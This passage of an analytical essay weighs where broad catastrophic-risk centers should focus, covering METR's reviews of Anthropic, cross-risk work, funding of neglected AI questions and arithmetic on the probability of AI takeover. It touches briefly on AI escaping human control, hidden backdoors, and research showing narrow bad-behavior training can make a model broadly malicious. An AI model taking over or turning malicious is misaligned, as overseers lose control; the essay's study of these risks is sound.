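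This is useful to know because good safeguards may keep the risk low, but if it is low only because the models can't yet do much damage, the next model could change that. Jurkovic and colleagues reached this conclusion from a single document, in what they called a "relatively lightweight" review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

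Outside review has also changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review based on changes it expected to appear in the public version of the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

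The November work relied on much better access. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began to let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over METR's published risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential details. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

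Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges is right that METR has nothing like a bank regulator's authority. But reviewers who had simply been captured would hardly have called their host's report far from adequate. Their information can also be valuable to governments and the public even if they can't enforce anything.

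METR is a mixed precedent for the centers. It is small, but it was formed specifically to evaluate AI models, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. To imitate it, CSER would have to hire similar people at university salaries. METR's staff have also said that companies' reluctance to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity does, so a second team might only end up waiting for access.

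Other kinds of scrutiny can be done from outside the company. In October, Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, published a list of nine Anthropic decisions that seemed at odds with its concern for safety. In a long reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled three of them better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei also wrote that the public benefits from having people "whose job is to scrutinize the actions of frontier AI companies".

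Evaluators also face the problem of what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls outside evaluation valuable but warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Risk analysts at a broad-mandate center may know something about judging safety claims on little evidence, because they have had to do it for nuclear war. The METR reviews are therefore a good reason for some centers to keep working on AI, though they do little to justify another center doing the same work as METR.

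### One core staff member

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has had the hardest time staying broad. Its core team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022, when the institute was already a decade old, then shrank to Seth Baum alone. One reason was the field's preference for work on single risks, but Baum wrote in GCRI's annual report that there was also "a lot that we could have done differently".

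GovAI, which works only on AI, grew from 11 researchers to 17 in 2025. The contrast shows what donors will pay for, but it is weak evidence about which work does more good. GovAI had other advantages, including its start inside a well-funded Oxford institute. A broad agenda is awkward to fund even when people like it, because each grant program covers one risk and most of the proposal falls outside its scope. Several teams at Open Philanthropy turned down ALLFED for roughly that reason.

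Baum kept GCRI open because he saw "a clear role for an independent institute working across the global catastrophic risks". Such an institute could assess how large and urgent the risks are, trace the connections between them, and look for solutions that make sense for all of them. He added that siloed work "can even be counterproductive by increasing one risk while reducing another".

For example, in a 2019 paper, Baum examined whether a program to prepare nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids would reduce the danger from asteroids by more than it increased the danger of war. By Ord's estimates, nuclear war poses 1,000 times as much existential risk as asteroids. Even if the program eliminated the asteroid risk, raising the nuclear risk by 0.1% of its current level would cancel the benefit. Specialists in asteroids or arms control have little reason to compare the two risks.

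This is real cross-risk work, and it doesn't require a large budget. It is less clear how much of it the world needs. A few careful papers might cover the worst trade-offs, so one or two people could be nearly enough. Even in its smallest year, GCRI published five papers, on subjects from the origin of COVID-19 to the risk that language models could take over the world, and advised 23 people who wanted to enter the field. But an institute with one core employee can close if that person falls ill or takes another job, and students have little reason to train for a field with so few jobs.

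### "AI plus something else"

Holz and Amadae would reject the choice between AI and the other risks, at least as it is usually posed. Amadae told Physics Today that the effects of different risks "spill over and can be intertwined", so studying several threats together allows "a broader-minded analysis".

Holz says that people who worry about AI are generally worried about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. To understand these threats, he says, "you have to look at their interconnections". He also says that XLab's students aren't satisfied with being told to pick one threat and work on it.

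The reply is right about some projects. If a center studies how AI could hasten a decision to launch nuclear missiles, a success reduces both dangers, and there is no point in asking which budget the work belongs to. To extend the earlier example, suppose a staff-year on a joint project produces 1 unit of AI work and 1.5 units of cross-risk work. Its value is w + 1.5, compared with 2w for AI alone and 2 for cross-risk work alone. The joint project is best if w is between 0.5 and 1.5, so it is a good choice for a center that isn't sure whether AI deserves priority. If w is 5, however, AI alone is worth 10 and the joint project only 6.5.

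The joint project also has to produce something that separate projects would not. If a staff-year gave only 1 unit of each, the center would do no better than if it split its time between the two subjects. To create the extra half unit, the researchers have to find an effect that both the AI specialists and the infrastructure specialists had missed. Calling a project "AI and infrastructure" isn't enough.

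Some dangers don't fit Holz's description. Jo Jiao, a Chicago student who helped start XLab's AI safety group, distinguishes between people who misuse AI and a superintelligent system that conspires against humans. Holz's examples mostly concern the first. Better defenses could also help against a hostile superintelligence, since it might use a pathogen or a cyberattack, but the most direct remedy is to build a system without hostile goals, which is a job for AI researchers. Volcanic eruptions don't fit the description either, because they can happen without AI.

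AI specialists also study how AI connects to other risks. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI might increase the danger of bioterrorism. If AI let another 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain. This is the kind of study broad-mandate centers aim to produce, but it came from an AI specialist. The centers' comparative advantage is probably clearer for connections that don't involve AI, such as the one between asteroids and nuclear weapons, because the growing AI organizations have no reason to study those.

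A center still has to choose which risks to focus on, whatever it believes about how they are connected. XLab, for example, narrowed its summer fellowship to AI and nuclear weapons.

### The cost of changing subject

Because skills don't transfer fully between fields, a center that is right to prefer another risk may still do less good by switching to it. Suppose a team does 2 units of good a year on AI. On biosecurity, it would do 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, and 3 in each year after that. After two years, it would have done 1 unit less by switching. After three years, the totals would be equal, and switching would come out ahead only in the fourth. A team with a two-year grant should therefore stay on AI, and so should one that expects the AI transition within three years.

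Generalists can probably take up new subjects faster. In 2025 Baum, alarmed by the state of American democracy, began to read political science, and by July 2026 had written seven articles on how politics affects catastrophic risk. Baum (2026) concluded that experts who quietly advise officials, as Baum had for years, cut ordinary citizens out of policy and leave nobody to push back when officials go wrong. Baum now wants to help organize citizens. This may be correct, but a risk analyst who takes up political organizing is competing with people who have done it all their lives. For a report on how militaries affect catastrophic risk, Baum instead brought in four co-authors who knew the subject well, which takes less work than learning it from scratch.

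FHI also shifted toward AI partly by hiring two technical staff, and the change took several years. Its members had to publish at AI conferences before skeptical engineers accepted that AI safety involved any real science. A center that leaves AI gives up that kind of credibility and has to earn it again among virologists or arms control experts.

Hiring new people may therefore be a better way to change a center's focus than retraining existing staff. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and offered to extend only about 30% of them. A team of fourteen like CSER's, with three-year contracts and the same renewal rate, would have about ten posts to fill within three years. That would be enough to change most of its program without retraining AI researchers as epidemiologists. Most universities and employees would find that turnover very harsh, but even half of it would free about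 five posts.

Hiring a biosecurity specialist also takes less away from AI safety than retraining an AI safety researcher in biosecurity. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarcer than money, and other organizations badly want them. If one leaves for GovAI or METR when a contract ends, and the center gives the post to a biosecurity specialist who couldn't find one elsewhere, biosecurity gains a researcher without AI safety losing one.

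## Neglected questions within AI

The calculations so far have treated AI risk as one field with one level of funding. But a center works on particular questions, and some of those may still receive hardly any funding or have few people working on them.

### How an average misleads

Suppose that AI's combined importance and tractability (k in the earlier formulas) is 50 times that of nuclear war. That is below the break-even factor of 60 for philanthropy, so with logarithmic returns an extra dollar does slightly more good on nuclear war. Suppose also that AI has two parts. One has 90% of AI's k and gets all but $10 million of the field's $1.8 billion. The other has the remaining 10% and gets the $10 million.

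| | k (nuclear war = 1) | Money a year | Good done by an extra dollar (nuclear war = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 | $30 million | 1 |
| AI as a whole | 50 | $1.8 billion | 0.83 |
| Crowded part of AI | 45 | $1.79 billion | 0.75 |
| Nearly empty part of AI | 5 | $10 million | 15 |

The field-wide figure of 0.83 applies only to a dollar that donors split the way existing funding is split, with more than 99 cents going to the crowded part. A dollar spent entirely on the nearly empty part does 15 times as much good as one spent on nuclear risk.

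Defining a problem narrowly isn't enough to produce this result, because a narrower problem is less important as well as less funded. In the example, the part of AI with almost no funding would rank below nuclear war if it had less than about 0.7% of AI's k. Nobody has measured such shares, so the argument depends on judgments about which questions matter.

Some parts of nuclear risk are also highly neglected, such as unofficial talks between experts, which get only a few million dollars a year. Comparing the most neglected part of AI with the average for nuclear work would repeat the same mistake in the other direction.

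### MacAskill's third way

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that much of the most valuable work now lies in such gaps. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he describes two common attitudes in the effective altruism movement. Some members see it as a legacy project that the AI safety field has overtaken, and others want it to return to its original causes. His "third way" is to work on problems that AI safety usually leaves out, to help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.

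The argument begins with the claim that AI safety can now recruit without much help. The field has its own institutions and fellowships, and MacAskill estimates that some employers offer new technical researchers around $1 million a year, including shares.

The second premise is that other questions raised by advanced AI have almost no such pipeline. MacAskill lists about a dozen, including these:

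- AI character, or how models should behave in the situations they meet, including when they should refuse or push back.
- AI welfare, or whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so.
- Concentration of power, for example if a small group used AI to carry out a coup.
- Damage to public reasoning from highly persuasive AI or from a flood of false information.
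- Space governance, or who may claim and use resources beyond Earth.

MacAskill then argues that the questions outside technical alignment and biological risk together matter at least as much as those two, and that they suit people who take ethics seriously and change their minds quickly. He concludes that someone who goes into one of these areas will generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety or safety-related governance. He suggests that perhaps 15% of effective altruists should work outside the movement's usual causes for now, and later 30% or more.

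The field's growth since 2022 supports the first premise. The claim about importance is much less certain. The post makes it only briefly and refers readers to longer essays. The claim is also about many areas combined, so a dozen areas could together matter as much as alignment even if several of them hardly mattered.

Ben Todd had found similar gaps a year and a half earlier, in more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd wrote that it was plausible the community paid too much attention to misaligned AI and too little to misuse and concentration of power. Very little work dealt with problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers wanted. The most common idea for a new organization was to use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. Digital sentience was the "hottest topic", though Todd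 doubted it was the most pressing.

This support is only partly independent, because the gaps Todd listed included MacAskill's list of "grand challenges". Todd also thought that neglected causes and projects had become harder to find because people and money were spread more efficiently.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist outside the movement, chairs the International AI Safety Report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he worries that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents. He said these issues get less attention from the media and the public than they deserve. His comment doesn't show how many people work on them or how much funding they receive.

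### Which gaps remain in 2026

Concentration of power is attracting money quickly. The November edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 recommended $63 million in grants, more than twice the top of its forecast. Almost half, $31.2 million, came through a "Freedom Track" for which the fund had forecast only $2 million to $4 million. The German investor Jan Beckers has also committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose stated subjects include power concentration.

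The Freedom Track's total overstates the funding for this one problem. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the people who choose the track's grants care especially about freedom from arbitrary interference by the powerful, but they consider every eligible application. The previous year's figures, which the fund sorted by applicants' stated aims, are smaller. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.1 million for applications aimed at freedom alone and $10.7 million for those aimed at both freedom and fairness.

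Work on AI-driven concentration of power is shorter of people than of money. Around the end of 2025, only a few dozen people at a handful of organizations worked on it, and fewer did so full-time. *New 80k problem profile* reports that some of them worry most about the head of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state doing so. 80,000 Hours now lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, alongside engineered pandemics, so the shortage of people may not last.

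AI welfare is also no longer a nearly empty field. *Digital minds in 2025* describes how a growing number of researchers, AI developers and funders began to take the formerly niche topic seriously that year. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026) reports that research training expanded in early 2026. Longview Philanthropy called for proposals in the summer, and Macroscopic Ventures lists AI welfare among its interests.

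Even within this neglected area, some questions have received less attention than others. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) singles out what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, which philosophers have discussed far less than whether such systems are conscious.

Whether work on public reasoning is neglected depends on whose work is counted. As a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out, researchers in AI ethics took up AI's effects on democracy without prompting from effective altruists. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) describes a group of ten foundations that has committed $500 million over five years to AI in the public interest. Its first grants included $3 million for a project on AI and civic life. Not all of the $500 million will go to public reasoning, but even a tenth would be $10 million a year.

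No funder's profile in the November bulletin names the remaining two questions, AI character and space governance, though Jaan Tallinn's interest in "positive moralities" and safety specifications for AI comes close to the first. Funders may still support this work without naming it, and MacAskill's own research group, Forethought, studies AI character. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill said that a handful of companies decide the character of AI systems and that only a few people work on it even at the leading ones. He compared deciding that character to choosing the personality of "the entire world's workforce". On this evidence, AI character looks more neglected than AI welfare, which gets more discussion, and space governance may be the most neglected of the five questions.

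### Few jobs and fewer mentors

A field with few people in it may not be able to use many newcomers, because it needs organizations to hire them and experienced people to supervise them. These needs limit its absorptive capacity, which is how much money or how many people it can use well at present. Todd thought that most of the gaps on his list could not yet take in many people.

MacAskill calls this the biggest reason for caution about his proposal. He expects a period in which a few people do the early research and build organizations while most pursue other careers but stay ready to switch later. He compares the situation to that of AI takeover and biological risk around 2014.

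One commenter was more worried, arguing that mentors and feedback are so scarce in these fields that newcomers could easily do harm by steering the fields in a poor direction early on. The commenter also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative, philosophical subjects because they enjoy them, which is a fair worry about any list that philosophers draw up.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A staff member at Open Philanthropy replied to MacAskill that the organization was open to more of these areas than it received applications for. There is also no general shortage of willing people. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes jobs that seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. If money and applicants are both available, the shortage is of organizations that can use the money to hire the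 applicants.

This objection is weaker against a center than against an individual. A graduate can't easily start a career in space governance if nobody is hiring, but a center can create a post, supervise a doctoral student or run a course. Returns may also rise at first in such a new field, though a center whose staff don't know the subject will face the same shortage of mentors at the start.

### If AI takeover is likely

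Someone who expects AI to take over may see little point in working on anything else. Toby Ord answered this with some arithmetic. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover, and let q be the share of the future's value that humanity would lose for other reasons even without one. Then:

> expected share of the future's value that survives = (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Ord's example sets both losses at 90%. MacAskill accepted the point but thought people who disagreed with him would give a lower figure for q, such as 50%.

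| | p | q | Value that survives now | If takeover risk falls to zero | If p and q both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| MacAskill's example | 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 41% |

In Ord's example, halving both losses does three times as much good as eliminating the takeover risk. In MacAskill's example, it does a little less good, but he thought halving both would probably be easier.

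A center can only make small changes, so a different comparison is more useful to it. Cutting p by a small fraction f saves f·p·(1 − q), and cutting q by the same fraction saves f·q·(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives:

> value of takeover work relative to other work = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

This ratio is 1 in Ord's example and 9 in MacAskill's. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, other work is the better use of a dollar in MacAskill's example as long as it gets less than a ninth as much money as preventing takeover. If nearly all of the $1.8 billion goes toward preventing takeover, the limit is about $200 million a year. The newer areas probably get less than that in total, though a broad definition of public-interest work would bring them closer to it. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 99%, the ratio is 99 and the limit is about $18 million.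 So the objection fails at a 90% risk but is strong at 99%.

The arithmetic is also based on the assumption that an AI system that doesn't take over would leave the other problems unsolved. Another commenter doubted this because they expected that once superintelligence exists "we will no longer have our hands on the wheel". On that view, work on AI character or democracy helps only if it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely. MacAskill expects people to hand over decisions to AI more gradually, over several years. That would leave time for the systems' character to affect how power is shared.

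Short timelines strengthen the case against the newer areas. MacAskill accepts that work on these areas would achieve less if AGI arrives within about three years, but he doesn't think extra work clearly does the most good under the shortest timelines. He argues that a very fast transition would be chaotic, with people "flying blind", while longer timelines leave more time for a field to grow. He was writing in October 2025, and forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's have since moved to earlier dates, so accepting his argument now requires more confidence in the slower scenarios.

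### Empty for a reason

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, suggested that some of these problems may have no solution in the time available. Settling questions about AI welfare may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long struggled to reach. Advanced AI may make power so likely to concentrate that no policy can prevent it. Dai feared that a movement built around such problems would become attached to its supposed solutions, making it harder to agree on a long pause in AI development.

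MacAskill replied that a center or donor should ask how much good it can expect to do, even if it doesn't solve the problem. He thought extra time has diminishing returns, so stretching the fastest period of AI progress from six months to a year helps at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty. He also named steps that don't require a complete solution, such as checking for hidden backdoors and agreeing that AI systems should obey the law.

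Dai answered that all of the problems may have to be solved. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and each decade of pause halves its chance of failure. For a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 12.5. For four independent problems that must all be solved, the first decade adds about 25 points and the second about 27, so the returns to extra time start to diminish later.

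MacAskill and Dai disagree partly about how valuable a long pause would be. A small center can't arrange one, so MacAskill's smaller steps matter more when it chooses a subject. For example, people can draft a law against using AI in a coup without understanding consciousness. But Dai's point is a good reason to ask what a project would achieve if the larger problem stayed unsolved, and to treat a neglected field as intractable if there is no answer.

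### The dispute over effective altruism's direction

Unlike MacAskill, many effective altruists have come to treat AI safety as nearly all that matters. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* calls the trend a "tidal wave" and takes 80,000 Hours' new focus on AI as its clearest sign. Supporters of the change think that effective altruism has already led them to the right problem, and that they can now build larger organizations and alliances without the movement's name and moral language.

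The essay criticizes this but acknowledges that it has brought AI organizations better recruits and more influence. It warns that people who seek influence to reduce existential risk may end up seeking it for its own sake. It also describes encounters with people who had finished a well-known AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk.

A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly complained that people compare causes until they settle on AI safety and then stop comparing. The commenter's example was interpretability research, which still gets a lot of money at Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite serious doubts about how much it will reduce existential risk. If projects within AI safety differ this much in value, the choice between them matters as well as the choice to work on AI.

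The third response is to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill encountered this mostly as a general mood, and the essay doesn't quite endorse it. It recommends that people who work on AI regularly compare their projects with the suffering of farmed animals and the deaths of children, and explain why their own work matters more. Global health and animal welfare also have plenty of supporters. According to the introduction to Wiblin's interview, effective giving grew by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion.

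None of the three responses is an argument for shifting a broad-mandate center's focus to nuclear war. The older causes lie outside the centers' remit, and those who put AI safety first would keep the centers focused on AI. MacAskill would keep work on biological risk and add the neglected AI questions. A center's directors can agree with any of these people about the movement and still reach a different conclusion about what their own staff should work on.

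### Questions for a broad center

Concentration of power is probably the best match for a center's staff. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential risk by the usual definition, and research on how one might arise depends more on political scientists, historians and lawyers than on computer chips. Some of the centers already do related work, such as Seth Baum's articles on American democracy and catastrophic risk.

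A mix of disciplines may be especially valuable here. One researcher who works on several of MacAskill's topics wrote that they would not choose to double the number of people working on all of them if every newcomer thought like a consequentialist, judging actions only by their results. That way of thinking can miss how culture and institutions change. A center that already employs anthropologists or legal scholars is partly protected against this.

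Space governance could suit centers with physicists and arms control experts, though they would need a good reason why it can't wait. AI character is harder to influence from outside, because only a few people decide it and they all work for AI companies. A university philosopher could write an excellent paper on when AI should refuse an order and never learn whether anyone at OpenAI had read it.

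Outside researchers sometimes influence AI companies' work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group that studies only AI and especially its worst possible outcomes, helped discover that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it malicious in general. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on this work. The center then led research on a simple way to prevent the effect by prompting models during training, and Anthropic found that the method worked.

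The center was asking for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. It had lost its executive director in January 2025 and its research director in August, and it had cut back its work to build a community of researchers. It took only four summer fellows from a record number of applicants, partly so that each would get good mentorship. Its research on the personalities of AI models is less neglected than when it began, now that AI companies are doing it too. FHI's greenhouse principle would suggest moving on to a question that few others are studying, but Cook plans to hire up to three more people for this research.
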